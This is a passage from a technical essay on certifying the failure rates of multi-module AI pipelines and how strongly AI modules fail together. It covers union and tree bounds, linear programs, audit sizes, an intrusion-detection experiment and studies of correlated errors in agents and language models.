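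Suppose the tests match the rates above. Each module fails on 35 of 1,000 letters, and the pairs fail together on 15, 14 and 12 of 1,000. The table compares the certified failure rates, at 95% confidence, with the bounds that unlimited data would give:

| Records | Unlimited data | 1,000 letters per test |
|---|---|---|
| Single failures, separate samples | 10.5% | 15% |
| Single and joint failures, separate samples | 7.6% | 14% |
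| Single and joint failures, same letters | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Letters with at least one failure | 7.0% | 8.5% |

The overlaps would lower the bound by 2.9 points with unlimited data, but by only about one point with separate samples of 1,000 letters, because the limits must allow for sampling error. The calculation uses three upper limits and three lower limits, and each needs 99.2% confidence for all six to hold at once. The lower limits certify only about half of the two overlaps on the tree.

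The third row avoids most of this slack by applying the tree to the counts before allowing for chance. If all the counts come from the same 1,000 letters, at most 35 + 35 + 35 − 15 − 14 = 76 letters had a failure. A single Clopper-Pearson limit on that count gives 9.1%. The insurer needs only the totals and the assurance that they refer to the same letters, not the full log. With two modules, the same subtraction gives the exact number of letters with a failure.

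Anyone who has the full log should count the system's failures directly, as the first section does and Li recommends. This gives the 8.5% in the last row. The tree is useful when nobody ran all the modules on the same letters or when only pairwise totals remain.

### A linear program over all outcomes

With four or more modules, the tree bound isn't always the best that the overlaps allow, and it can't make use of triple counts. Bhardwaj and colleagues developed a certificate that accepts counts for any groups of modules. It works with successes instead of failures:

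1. List every pattern of success and failure. Four modules have 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Each pattern has an unknown probability, and together these probabilities add up to 1.
2. For each group of modules with joint records, find the share of tasks on which the whole group succeeded, and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for it. With J groups and an allowed error of 5%, each end of each interval gets an error of 5%/(2J).
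3. Consider all assignments of probabilities to the patterns that are consistent with every interval. A linear program finds the one with the lowest probability that all modules succeed, and this lowest value is the certified success rate.

By the union bound, all the true rates lie within their intervals with probability at least 95%. When they do, the true probabilities of the patterns satisfy the program's constraints, so its minimum can't be above the true success rate. The proof assumes that the test tasks are independent draws from one distribution, but it assumes nothing about how the modules' failures relate.

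If the group rates were known exactly, the result would also be the best possible, since some assignment with those rates attains the minimum. The program is a modern form of the approach to Boole's problem described in section two. It has an equivalent form, called the dual program, which searches for weights on the measured rates. For an upper bound on the chance of any failure, the weights that apply to a pattern must add up to at least 1 if the pattern includes a failure, and never to less than 0. The tree bound is one such choice, with a weight of 1 on each single failure rate and −1 on each overlap in the tree.

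Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the method to four AI agents that had attempted the same 717 tasks. All four succeeded on 53.3% of them.

| Groups counted | Range if the measured rates were exact | Certified success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single modules and pairs (10 groups) | 50.8% to 55.7% | 24.55% |
| Single modules, pairs and triples (14 groups) | 52.7% to 53.4% | 41.16% |

Adding the triples raised the certified success rate by 16.6 points. Only about 2 of these points came from a smaller identification gap, as measured by the rise in the lower end of the exact range. The other 14.6 came from less sampling slack, even though the data were the same 717 tasks.

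More detailed counts reduce the slack because fewer estimation errors have to add up. One valid lower limit on four-way success, using only singles and pairs, is

s₁₂ + s₂₃ + s₃₄ − s₂ − s₃,

where s₁₂ is the rate at which modules 1 and 2 both succeed, and so on. A certificate has to allow for errors in all five rates at once. With triples, s₁₂₃ + s₂₃₄ − s₂₃ is also valid and contains only three. The linear program chooses the best combination for the data.

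In the extreme case, a direct audit counts the tasks on which all four modules succeeded, so it has to allow for sampling error in only one count. There were 382 such tasks, from which the Clopper-Pearson method certifies about 50%. The triple counts certify about 9 points less.

Extra counts can also weaken the certificate, because sharing the 5% error among more intervals makes each one wider. If the assembler divides the error in advance among all the groups it might use, adding a count never lowers the certified rate. For the agents, doing this lowered the certificate based on singles and pairs by about one point, to 23.57%, and left the one with triples unchanged.

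The number of patterns doubles with each module and exceeds a million at twenty. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest splitting large systems into parts and combining the parts' certificates, but they don't measure how much this loosens the guarantee. Ramachandra and Natarajan note that checking whether any system could have a given set of exact overlaps is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for large numbers of modules. If only lower limits on the overlaps are available, a known method computes the best upper bound on the chance of any failure in polynomial time, according to *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables*. For a long chain, the insurer could therefore discard the upper limits on the overlaps and still get a valid bound.

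### Why a fitted dependence model can fail

An assembler with only single and pairwise counts could also fill in the missing information with a statistical model. A common choice is the one-factor Gaussian copula, which assumes that each task has a hidden difficulty affecting all the modules, that each module also has its own random variation, and that a module fails when the combination of the two passes a threshold. Both parts follow normal distributions. Once fitted to the single and pairwise rates, the model gives one figure for the whole system's success rate. The assembler can then refit the model to resampled data many times (the bootstrap) to get a lower confidence limit.

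Bhardwaj and colleagues show how this goes wrong with an example in which each of three modules succeeds on 60% of tasks and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The fitted Gaussian model estimates that all three succeed together on 39.2% of tasks, but the same single and pairwise rates are compatible with any figure from 33.0% to 46.5%. At 33.0%, no task has exactly two modules failing. Under the Gaussian model some tasks do, but single and pairwise counts can't distinguish the two cases.

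They then simulated 200 audits at each of four sample sizes, once with data from the Gaussian model and once with data from the system whose true success rate is 0.330. The table shows how often the model's lower limit was correct, meaning no higher than the true success rate. The limit should be correct in 95% of audits.

| Tasks per audit | Data from the Gaussian model | Data from the other system |
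|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

More data makes the certificate worse because it reduces only the sampling slack, which is the distance between the lower limit and the model's figure of 0.392. The slack shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the model's own error of 0.062 stays the same. A small audit sometimes has enough slack to cover this error by accident, but as the audit grows, the lower limit approaches 0.392, which is above the true success rate of 0.330. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that whenever the model overstates the success rate, the chance of a correct certificate tends to zero as n grows.

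The linear program's certificate was correct in all 1,600 simulated audits. It allows for 0.330 from the start, so more data raises its limit towards 0.330, not 0.392.

The simulation used the least favourable system that fits the single and pairwise rates, so it doesn't show how often fitted models overstate reliability in practice. When the data came from the Gaussian model, the fitted limit worked as intended. But an assembler can't tell which situation applies from the counts used to fit the model. A count of the tasks on which all three modules succeeded would reveal the error, but an assembler who had that count wouldn't need the model.

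### How large the audit has to be

Suppose the retriever and the extractor fail together on 0.1% of letters, so q₁₂ = 0.001. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit on the overlap is above zero only if the audit finds at least one joint failure. An audit of n letters finds none with probability (1 − q₁₂)ⁿ. To keep this probability at or below β, the insurer needs

n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − q₁₂) ≈ ln(1/β) / q₁₂.

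With β = 5%, that is 2,995 letters. An overlap of 2% would take only 149.

Other methods can't do much better. If two modules never failed together, no audit would find a joint failure, and a method with confidence 1 − δ could then claim a positive overlap with probability at most δ. The same limit applies when modules with a real overlap happen to show no joint failure, because the data look the same. Li uses this to derive a minimum of ln(β + δ) / ln(1 − q₁₂) letters for any valid method. With both error rates at 5%, the minimum is 2,302. Li rounds in one direction to simplify the formula, and the same argument without rounding gives 2,943, just under the number that the Clopper-Pearson method needs.

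An audit large enough to detect an overlap may certify only a small part of it. With one joint failure in 2,995 letters, the insurer can certify an overlap of only 0.0017%. With three, the expected number, it can certify 0.027%. To certify about half of the true 0.1%, it would need about 9,000 letters with nine joint failures among them, which would lower the bound for the two-module chain by 0.05 percentage points. An overlap this small is hardly worth auditing for a chain, because the identification gap is only 0.1 points.

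The same audit is far more useful for a redundant pair, because finding no joint failures in 2,995 letters certifies a failure rate of at most 0.1%, as in section two.

An insurer with a chain usually wants to know whether the failure rate is below a target. The required audit size then grows in proportion to 1/γ², where γ is the margin between the target and the true rate. Li gives a number of letters that is always sufficient for a direct count of system failures, and a minimum below which no valid method can succeed. The table shows both for a pipeline with a true failure rate of 7%, at 95% confidence and with a 95% chance of passing the audit. The middle column gives the approximate size needed with the Clopper-Pearson method.

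| Target | Minimum for any method | Clopper-Pearson | Li's sufficient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 950 | 6,700 |
| 8% | 2,200 | 7,500 | 59,900 |

Reducing the margin from three points to one makes the audit about eight times as large. Li's sufficient sizes are much larger than necessary here because they are based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for a rate near 7% varying less between samples than one near 50%.

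Proving that modules sometimes fail together can therefore be much easier than proving that the pipeline meets its target. In the earlier example with separate samples, 1,000 letters per test were more than enough to show that the failures of each pair of modules overlap. But the resulting certificate was 14%, so the insurer could not have promised a failure rate of at most 10%, even though the true rate was 7%.

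## What price has been measured in a working pipeline?

The insurer's figures are invented, but Li measured the value of joint access in a working pipeline that detects network intrusions. This was the main experiment in the August 2026 preprint on security agents. On average, adding separate limits for the two modules gave a certified failure rate of 10.6%, while a direct joint audit gave 8.6%. Only part of that difference comes from dependence between the modules.

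### Two modules, twelve configurations

The category module reads a record of network traffic (a flow) and classifies it as normal or as one of four kinds of attack. The variant module then names the specific form of the attack. For denial-of-service attacks, which overload a server, the variants are four attack tools, such as Slowloris. Both modules use the same language model, with a separate set of extra trained weights for each task. Each module returns a conformal prediction set, and the pipeline fails on a flow if either set omits the true label.

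Li tested six open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters (three sizes of Qwen-3, Gemma-2 9B, LLaMA-3 8B and Mistral 7B) on two public datasets, which makes twelve configurations:

| Dataset | Attack | Calibration flows | Audit flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Denial of service | 500 | 3,500 |
| RT-IoT2022 | Probing a network for weak points | 150 | 1,376 |

Each module had a failure budget of 5%, so the union bound for the pipeline was 10%. Li repeated the calibration and the audit on five random splits of the same flows, which gave 60 calibrated chains.

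The variant module runs once on the original flow for each category in the category module's set. As in the question-answering system described earlier, passing on the whole set keeps the downstream certificate valid. However, the audit for each dataset contained only flows from one kind of attack, so the failure rates don't cover normal traffic that the pipeline mistakes for an attack.

With the 10% budget, the pipeline failed on 7.3% of flows on average, but one configuration, LLaMA-3 8B on CIC-IDS-2018, failed on 10.6%. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which limits the average failure rate over calibrations. With budgets of 5% and 20%, all twelve configurations stayed within the limit, and the average failure rates were 3.0% and 15.1%.

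### The two headline figures

Li calculated three upper bounds on the failure rate of the calibrated chains. The five splits reuse many of the same flows, so pooling them would have counted those flows several times. Li instead computed limits for each split at 99% confidence and averaged them. The table shows the averages over all twelve configurations:

| Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Upper limits for the two modules, added together | 10.6% |
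| The same sum, minus a lower limit on the overlap | 9.9% |
| Upper limit from a direct count of pipeline failures | 8.6% |
| Observed failure rate | 7.3% |

According to the abstract, the direct audit is 13.7% tighter than the union bound, and the modular certificate in the second row is 0.6% tighter. Both percentages are relative to the 10% budget. Before rounding, the bound is 8.63% for the direct audit and 9.94% for the modular certificate.

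The budget is a poor baseline because it limits the average failure rate over possible calibrations, whereas the audits certify chains that Li had already calibrated. An assembler who tested the same chains without joint records would have certified a bound of 10.6%. The direct audit lowers that bound by 2.0 percentage points, or 19%, and subtracting the certified overlap instead lowers it by 0.7 points.

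Li also reports an estimate of 8.6%, calculated from the modules' budgets and the correlation between their failures. It matches the direct audit by coincidence and has no guarantee. In two configurations it was lower than the observed failure rate.

### What joint access contributed

The 9.9% certificate needs joint access to both modules, although Li interprets the difference between 9.9% and 8.6% as the effect of not having it. Counting the flows on which both modules failed requires pass/fail records from both for the same flows. With two modules, those records also give the exact number of pipeline failures, so an assembler who can compute the 9.9% can also compute the 8.6%.

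The 1.3-point difference is sampling slack, which arises because the modular certificate combines three confidence limits and the direct audit uses only one. With unlimited data, both certificates would fall to the pipeline's true failure rate.

The two certificates also seem to hold at different confidence levels. The direct audit has a 1% chance of error on each split, or at most 5% over all five. The modular certificate needs three limits per split, and the published failure rates reproduce its value only if each limit has its own 1% chance of error. The union bound then guarantees that all fifteen limits hold together with only 85% confidence. Splitting the 1% among the three limits would raise the modular certificate to about 10.4% and erase its 0.6% advantage over the budget.

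The observed rates show what joint access is worth apart from sampling slack. These averages come from Li's results for each configuration:

| | CIC-IDS-2018 | RT-IoT2022 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the modules' failure rates | 10.1% | 6.8% | 8.4% |
| Overlap | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Pipeline failure rate | 9.8% | 4.8% | 7.3% |

If these are the true rates, unlimited separate testing would certify 8.4% and unlimited joint testing 7.3%. The 2.0 points between the separate limits and the direct audit therefore consist of an identification gap of 1.1 points and 0.9 points of sampling slack. (At equal confidence, the slack would be about 1.2 points.)

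The 1.4-point difference between the budget and the direct audit breaks down differently. The modules failed less often than their budgets allowed, which lowers the bound by 1.6 points, and the overlap lowers it by another 1.1. Sampling slack adds back 1.3. An assembler could have found the 1.6 points by testing each module alone, so more than half of the 2.7-point reduction before slack does not come from dependence.

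Most of those 1.6 points come from RT-IoT2022, where each module failed on about 3.4% of flows. With 150 calibration flows, the conformal rank rule gives an expected failure rate of 4.6%, so rounding explains only a small part of the shortfall. The rest may come from chance differences between five small calibration sets or from tied scores.

Li also tried unequal budgets. With 5% for each module, the pipeline failed on 7.7% of flows in this experiment. Giving the category module 7% and the variant module 3% produced the same rate, and the reverse produced 8.2%. With a total budget of 5%, equal shares did better than both alternatives, by 0.6 and 0.8 points. Overlap may be part of the reason. Two modules that each fail on 5% of flows can fail together on up to 5%, compared with at most 3% for modules that fail on 7% and 3%.

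### Where the audit fell short of 10%

The direct audit certified a failure rate below 10% in 7 of the 12 configurations. The seven were all six RT-IoT2022 configurations, with bounds from 5.2% to 8.3%, and one CIC-IDS-2018 configuration. Of the 60 calibrated chains, 38 had a bound below 10%.

Li attributes the weaker results on CIC-IDS-2018 to small overlaps, between 0.1% and 0.5% of flows. A more direct explanation is that the modules used almost their whole budget. Three of the six configurations failed on about 10% of flows or more, and if those are the true rates, a larger audit wouldn't help them. A pipeline that failed at the dataset's average rate of 9.75% would need an audit of roughly 150,000 flows to have a 95% chance of being certified below 10%.

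In an earlier experiment with only 397 audit flows from CIC-IDS-2018 and 109 from RT-IoT2022, the average bound was 12.4%, worse than the budget. Two configurations showed no joint failures. Li calculated that a 95% chance of seeing at least one would require between 102 and 2,966 flows, depending on the configuration. In the larger audit, 56 of the 60 chains had a certified overlap above zero.

Li attributes the change from 12.4% to 8.6% purely to audit size. That is the likely explanation, although the calibration sets also grew, from 100 to 500 flows on one dataset and from 30 to 150 on the other. With 30 flows, the threshold for a 5% budget is the highest calibration score, and the expected failure rate is 3.2%, compared with 4.6% for 150 flows. This difference should have favoured the smaller audit.

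### Most failures were empty sets

The prediction sets almost never contained more than one label. The category module omitted the true label on just over 4% of flows, including about 3.6% where it returned an empty set. The variant module omitted the true label on 4.4%, including 4.3% where its set was empty. Most of the failures Li counted were therefore cases where a module returned no label.

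Calibrating an accurate classifier to a fixed failure rate produces empty sets. The variant module's most probable answer was right at least 99.9% of the time on a balanced test set. But allowing a 5% failure rate puts the threshold near the 95th percentile of the true labels' scores, so about 5% of true labels are left out even if the classifier ranks every one of them first. For example, in Li's later test on unfamiliar traffic, the LLaMA-3 8B category module calibrated on CIC-IDS-2018 had a threshold of 0.0142, so a label needed a probability of at least 98.58% to enter the set. If the model gives the correct category a probability of 97%, the set is empty, because every other category is less probable.

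Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, call the inputs with empty sets the null region. They explain that it can appear when the classes are easy to tell apart relative to the required coverage, in which case the user may be able to set a lower failure rate. Their simplest remedy is to fill each empty set with the classifier's most probable label. This never removes a correct label, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

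One of Li's comparisons suggests that filling the empty sets would help. When the pipeline used only the category module's most probable label instead of its prediction set, the failure rate fell in all twelve configurations, from 7.3% to 5.7% on average. Li still recommends the prediction sets, because the most probable label has no guarantee. Filling the empty sets would keep the guarantee, and because a filled set always includes the most probable label, it would fail no more often than that label alone. Most of the remaining failures came from the variant module, whose empty sets could be filled in the same way.

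Kotte's method, joint calibration on the largest score, gives a tighter guarantee and is meant to shrink prediction sets, but nearly all the sets here already contained at most one label. Li did not run this method, but on RT-IoT2022, where the pipeline failed on 4.8% of flows, calibrating it jointly to a 10% failure rate would mainly have produced more empty sets.

An operator can see an empty set and send the flow to an analyst, but a wrong label may go unnoticed. The average set sizes and failure rates imply that the pipeline was confident in a wrong label on only about half a percent of flows. A certificate could count only these errors as failures, but a system that never acts would satisfy it. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026), a companion preprint, points out that the rate of wrong actions is how often the system acts multiplied by how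 often it is wrong when it acts. A system that acts on 4% of alerts and is always wrong therefore meets a 5% limit. To rule out such systems, the preprint also requires a minimum rate of action.

### A correlation that came from the labels

In an earlier version of the experiment, Li found an average correlation of 0.78 between the modules' failures. In that version, the second module had to name the attack's entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Each traffic category corresponded to exactly one entry, so on all 20,958 audited flows the second label was just another name for the first. The insurer would have the same problem if one module classified a loss as fire, water or theft and another chose the department that handles that type of loss.

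Li proves that labels related in this way make failures coincide. Suppose a fine-grained label, such as an attack variant, always belongs to one coarse category. Suppose also that whenever a fine label is in its module's prediction set, the matching category is in the other module's set. If the coarse set omits the true category, the fine set can't contain the true label. Every coarse failure is then also a fine failure. If the modules fail at rates p_c (coarse) and p_f (fine), the overlap is p_c and the correlation is

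ρ = √(p_c(1 − p_f) / (p_f(1 − p_c))).

When the two rates are equal, the correlation is 1. Rates of 3.1% and 5% give 0.78.

The overlap is real, so a certificate that subtracts it is valid. But the overlap comes from the definition of the task, so it is not evidence about whether models tend to fail on the same inputs. The companion preprint also assigns one catalogue entry to each category, which is harmless there because its system makes only one decision.

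After Li replaced the catalogue entries with attack variants, the average correlation fell to 0.30. The correlation-based estimate of the pipeline's failure rate went from 37% to 14% below the budget.

The average of 0.30 describes neither dataset well. On CIC-IDS-2018, the correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.05, with a mean of 0.01. On RT-IoT2022, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.58. Both extremes on RT-IoT2022 came from Qwen-3 models, the lowest from the 32-billion-parameter model and the highest from the 14-billion-parameter model.

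Li then tested whether failures coincide because both modules run on the same model. The test compared the original pipeline with every pairing of two different models, and with a control that shuffled the flows so that the two modules' results no longer referred to the same ones:

| Pairing | CIC-IDS-2018 | RT-IoT2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model for both modules | 0.013 | 0.513 |
| Different models | 0.028 | 0.509 |
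| Same model, shuffled flows | −0.004 | 0.006 |

(The 0.513 differs from the earlier 0.58 because the random splits were different.)

Using two different models barely changed the correlation, while shuffling the flows removed it. Li concludes that some flows are difficult for every model, and that sharing a model adds nothing detectable. But a moderate effect is still possible. On RT-IoT2022, the failures had a covariance of 0.018 when both modules used the same model, and the 95% interval for the part due to sharing extends up to 0.0053, or 29% of that total.

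All six models were also trained on the same data, so a flow may be difficult for all of them because that data lacked similar examples. Most failures were empty sets, so the correlation mainly shows that the modules had low confidence on the same flows, not that they gave wrong answers on them.

### Traffic from another network

All these certificates require new flows to be drawn in the same way as the calibration flows. To see what happens otherwise, Li took category modules calibrated on one dataset and ran them on 2,000 flows from the other, with all six models and in both directions. In all twelve tests, the prediction set omitted the true category for every flow. Li could not test the variant module this way because the two datasets have different attack variants.

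In some of these tests, accuracy fell much less than coverage. The most probable answer was correct for 0.6% to 78% of flows, and Gemma-2 and LLaMA-3 stayed above 77% when they moved from CIC-IDS-2018 to RT-IoT2022. Coverage still fell to zero because the models were less confident on unfamiliar traffic. With Qwen-3 32B calibrated on RT-IoT2022, a category was included only if its probability was at least 98.8%. On CIC-IDS-2018, the model never gave the true category more than 86.6%, so the true category was always left out.

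Between 96% and 100% of the prediction sets were empty. Adding the most probable label to each empty set would have raised coverage to at least the model's accuracy, so the 100% failure rate exaggerates how much the models' predictions had worsened. Still, large drops in accuracy are common when intrusion detectors move between networks. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites a study by Cantone and colleagues in which four classifiers were nearly perfect on one dataset and no better than chance on three variants of it.

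An operator can notice such a change without knowing any true labels, because a 5% budget should leave at most about 5% of sets empty. Anyone who fills the empty sets should therefore still count them. But this count does not catch errors in non-empty sets. When Gemma-2 was moved from RT-IoT2022 to CIC-IDS-2018, it returned a non-empty set on 4.3% of flows, and all of those sets were wrong.

### The limits of two datasets

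Li left out a third dataset, HIKARI-2021, because none of the six models learned to distinguish its attack variants better than chance. Li suspected two faults in the preparation of the training data but confirmed neither. With that dataset excluded, every remaining variant module was almost perfectly accurate. A less accurate module would often return several labels, and a tighter guarantee could then save analysts work by shortening those lists.

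The pipeline also had only two modules, so it couldn't show how much uncertainty pairwise records leave in a longer chain. Li's result for three modules is an extrapolation from the two-module correlation.

The data may contain errors. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists problems users found in CIC-IDS-2018 and a related dataset, including duplicated packets, incorrectly constructed flows and wrong labels. Other researchers have since published corrected versions. A wrong label can make a correct answer count as a failure, and near-identical flows in an audit provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Li kept flows with identical text from appearing in both the training and test data, but the audit itself may still contain repeats. All 60 chains also draw on the same two pools of flows, 4,000 from one dataset and 1,526 from the other.

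## How strongly do AI modules fail together?

In Li's intrusion-detection pipelines, the average correlation between the two modules' failures was about 0.01 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other. An insurer with no joint records would like to know which to expect. Experiments with language models, AI agents and a simulated robot offer some guidance. But how much a correlation matters also depends on how often the modules fail and how the insurer combines them.

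### The same correlation in a chain and in a redundant pair

If two modules each fail at rate p, a correlation ρ between their failures adds ρp(1 − p) to the rate at which both fail, and takes the same amount off the rate at which at least one fails. That amount is never more than half of the failure rate that independence predicts for the chain, but it can be many times the rate that independence predicts for a redundant pair. For a correlation of 0.3:

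| Each module fails on | At least one fails, if independent | At least one fails, if correlated | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 56.8% | 16% | 23.2% |
| 5% | 9.75% | 8.33% | 0.25% | 1.68% |
| 1% | 1.99% | 1.69% | 0.01% | 0.31% |
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.17% | 0.0001% | 0.03% |

The correlation never lowers the chain's failure rate by more than about 15%. The redundant pair fails 1.45 times as often as independence predicts in the top row and 300 times as often in the bottom row. An insurer who assumes independence therefore underestimates a redundant pair's failure rate by a larger factor when its modules are more reliable.

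A negative correlation reverses both effects. It could arise if a developer trained the second extractor on the letters the first got wrong.

### Why positive correlation between pairs is not enough

With three or more modules, positive correlation between every pair doesn't determine whether a system fails more or less often than it would if its modules failed independently. Li's invented System B, described earlier, has only positive pairwise correlations, yet as a chain it fails more often than it would under independence. System A has the same pairwise counts, but all three modules fail on only 4% of inputs, compared with 12.5% under independence, so a redundant system can be safer than one whose modules fail independently.

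Association, the stronger condition that Li uses, rules out both cases. It requires that two quantities never have a negative covariance if both can only rise as more modules fail. "Modules 1 and 2 both fail" and "module 3 fails" are two such quantities, so under association all three modules fail at least as often as the product of their failure rates. "At least one of modules 1 and 2 fails" and "module 3 fails" give the corresponding result for a chain. Adding one module at a time extends both results to any number of modules:

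P(all fail) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

P(none fail) ≥ (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

For two modules, association is equivalent to non-negative correlation. System B violates association because at least one of its first two modules fails on 92% of the inputs that the third handles correctly, but on only 54% of those where the third fails.

Bhardwaj and colleagues write the gap between a chain's true success rate and the product of its modules' success rates as a sum of covariances, each between one module's success and the joint success of all the later modules. For a chain of three, one of these terms is the covariance between module 1's success and the joint success of modules 2 and 3, which cannot be computed from records that cover only two modules at a time.

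Association does hold, for example, when some letters are harder than others for every module and modules fail independently on letters of equal difficulty. Suppose 90% of letters are clear and each of two modules fails on 1% of them, while the other 10% are blurred and each module fails on 41% of those. Each module then fails on 5% of all letters. Both fail on 1.69%, nearly seven times the 0.25% that independence would give, and the correlation is 0.30. Neither module affects the other, and their developers need not share any code or data.

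Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. One proposal for making critical software reliable was to have several teams write the same program separately and then take a vote among the programs' outputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of the assumption that such programs would fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran them all on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

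### Two agents with one model

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether AI agents fail together because they run on the same language model. They registered their hypotheses, sample sizes and main measure before collecting results. In each of 18,000 missions, one agent worked on a retail or finance task, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and handed over to a second agent. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, checked both agents' outputs.

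The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran one of three models, on 6,000 missions each:

| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both fail, as a share of missions with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90.0% |
| Ministral 8B, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 73.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79.4% |

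The 90.0% is a share of only those missions on which at least one agent failed. The overlap as used so far, the chance that both agents fail on a given mission, is 36.3%, compared with 14.6% under independence. In a chain, where both agents must succeed, the pair would have failed on 40.3% of missions, far fewer than the 61.9% expected under independence. A second copy of the same model would have been nearly useless as a check on the first, since it succeeded on only 8% of the missions that the first agent failed.

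Some of this overlap may come from the handoff, because a failed first step gives the second agent worse input. But the handoff can't explain all of it, because failures also coincided in two smaller designs where the agents never saw each other's output. When three workers attempted each mission separately, two with the same model both failed on 83% of the missions that at least one of them failed. Giving one of them a different model lowered this to between 62% and 64%.

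Two of the three workers in that design kept the same model throughout and so served as a control. The dependence between them did not change significantly in any of fifteen comparisons, which counts against explanations such as a shift in the mix of tasks or a problem with a provider's servers.

Changing the model reduced the dependence between failures in all three designs. Changing the vendor as well made no consistent further difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that it would, and they report a null result. The experiment used only one model from the same vendor and one from another, so it provides little evidence about vendors in general.

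The practical gain from using a different model was also modest. The overlap fell from 36.3% with two copies of one model to 33.1% with Gemma. Part of that drop may be due to chance, since each group of missions was drawn separately and the first agent also failed slightly less often in the Gemma group.

Both agents failed on nearly 40% of missions in most conditions, far above the 5% limit a certified module might have to meet. The missions came from six task generators, and every agent had to answer within 160 tokens (word fragments). If one kind of task is too hard for all mid-sized models, or needs a longer answer than the limit allows, unrelated models will fail on it together. The overall counts don't show how many joint failures came from such tasks and how many came from weaknesses that only copies of one model share. The substitute models also differed in ability, so the experiment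 can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a weaker one.

Another test used a more reliable first agent, which ran Grok 4.5. In 1,901 missions, the first agent failed on 33 and the second on 113, including the same 33. They failed together on 1.7% of missions, about 17 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. These agents also worked in sequence, so the first agent's mistakes may have caused the second's.

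### When a lower number means a worse pair

The percentage in the last column of the main experiment's table is lower for Ministral (73.6%) than for Gemma (79.4%), but this does not necessarily mean that the agents' failures were less closely linked with Ministral. Both agents failed more often with Ministral. The percentage is lower because Ministral, a weaker model, failed alone on 757 missions, compared with 225 for Gemma. Those solo failures enlarge the total on which the percentage is based, whether or not the shared failures are related.

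The correlation coefficient has the same defect, as does Kendall's tau, the measure that Bhardwaj and colleagues had registered. An invented example for the insurer makes it easier to see. The current extractor fails on 100 of 1,000 letters, and the insurer can pair it with an equally good one or with a weaker one:

| | Equally good partner | Weaker partner |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 60 | 95 |
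| Only the current extractor fails | 40 | 5 |
| Only the partner fails | 40 | 205 |
| Neither fails | 860 | 695 |
| Both fail, as a share of letters with any failure | 43% | 31% |
| Correlation | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Odds ratio | 32 | 64 |

The weaker partner corrects only 5 of the current extractor's 100 failures, while the other partner corrects 40. Yet the weaker partner looks more independent by both the share and the correlation, because unequal failure rates limit how high these measures can go. When one module fails on 10% of letters and the other on 30%, the share can't exceed 33% and the correlation can't exceed 0.51, however closely the failures are linked.

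The odds ratio avoids these ceilings. It divides the odds that one module fails when the other has failed by the odds that it fails when the other has succeeded. In the main experiment it was 784 for two copies of the same model, 131 when that model was paired with Ministral and 107 with Gemma. The last two did not differ significantly. Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they chose to emphasise this measure only after seeing the other measures reverse. They had registered a prediction that Kendall's tau would be lower with a different vendor's model than with a second copy of the same model, and the test confirmed it.

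An odds ratio cannot replace the overlap in a certificate. The pair that included Grok had the largest odds ratio in the study, nearly 1,500, but its two agents both failed on only 1.7% of missions.

### Making the same mistake

Two modules can make different errors on the same letter, and some redundant designs use this to catch errors. The insurer's paired extractors send a letter to a clerk when they disagree, so a wrong amount gets through only if both return the same wrong amount. If both are wrong at once on 2% of letters and return the same amount on 60% of those, 1.2% of all letters get through with a wrong amount.

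*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. For 349 models on a harder set with up to ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. The insurer can't tell from these figures how often both models are wrong. The figures also come from multiple-choice tests, while an extractor can misread an amount in many ways, so the 60% is only an illustration for the paired extractors.

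Accuracy predicted agreement better than a shared developer did. The regression for the 71 models predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 60% of their shared errors, rising to 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. A shared developer adds only 2 points in that dataset and 7 in the larger one. Different companies can also sell nearly the same product. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

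Accurate models may agree when they are wrong partly because of which questions they still get wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong options are closer to the truth and that better models tend to choose them. A mistake in the answer key would also make models appear to share errors, since those that all gave the right answer would be marked wrong together.

The trend with accuracy also appears under a different measure. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, calculated

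κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. On both benchmarks, similarity rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the rise.

Better models can share a larger part of their errors and still fail together less often. For example, two models that are each wrong on 20% of letters might both be wrong on 8%, while two better models that are each wrong on 5% might both be wrong on 3%. Both studies predate the models of the past year.

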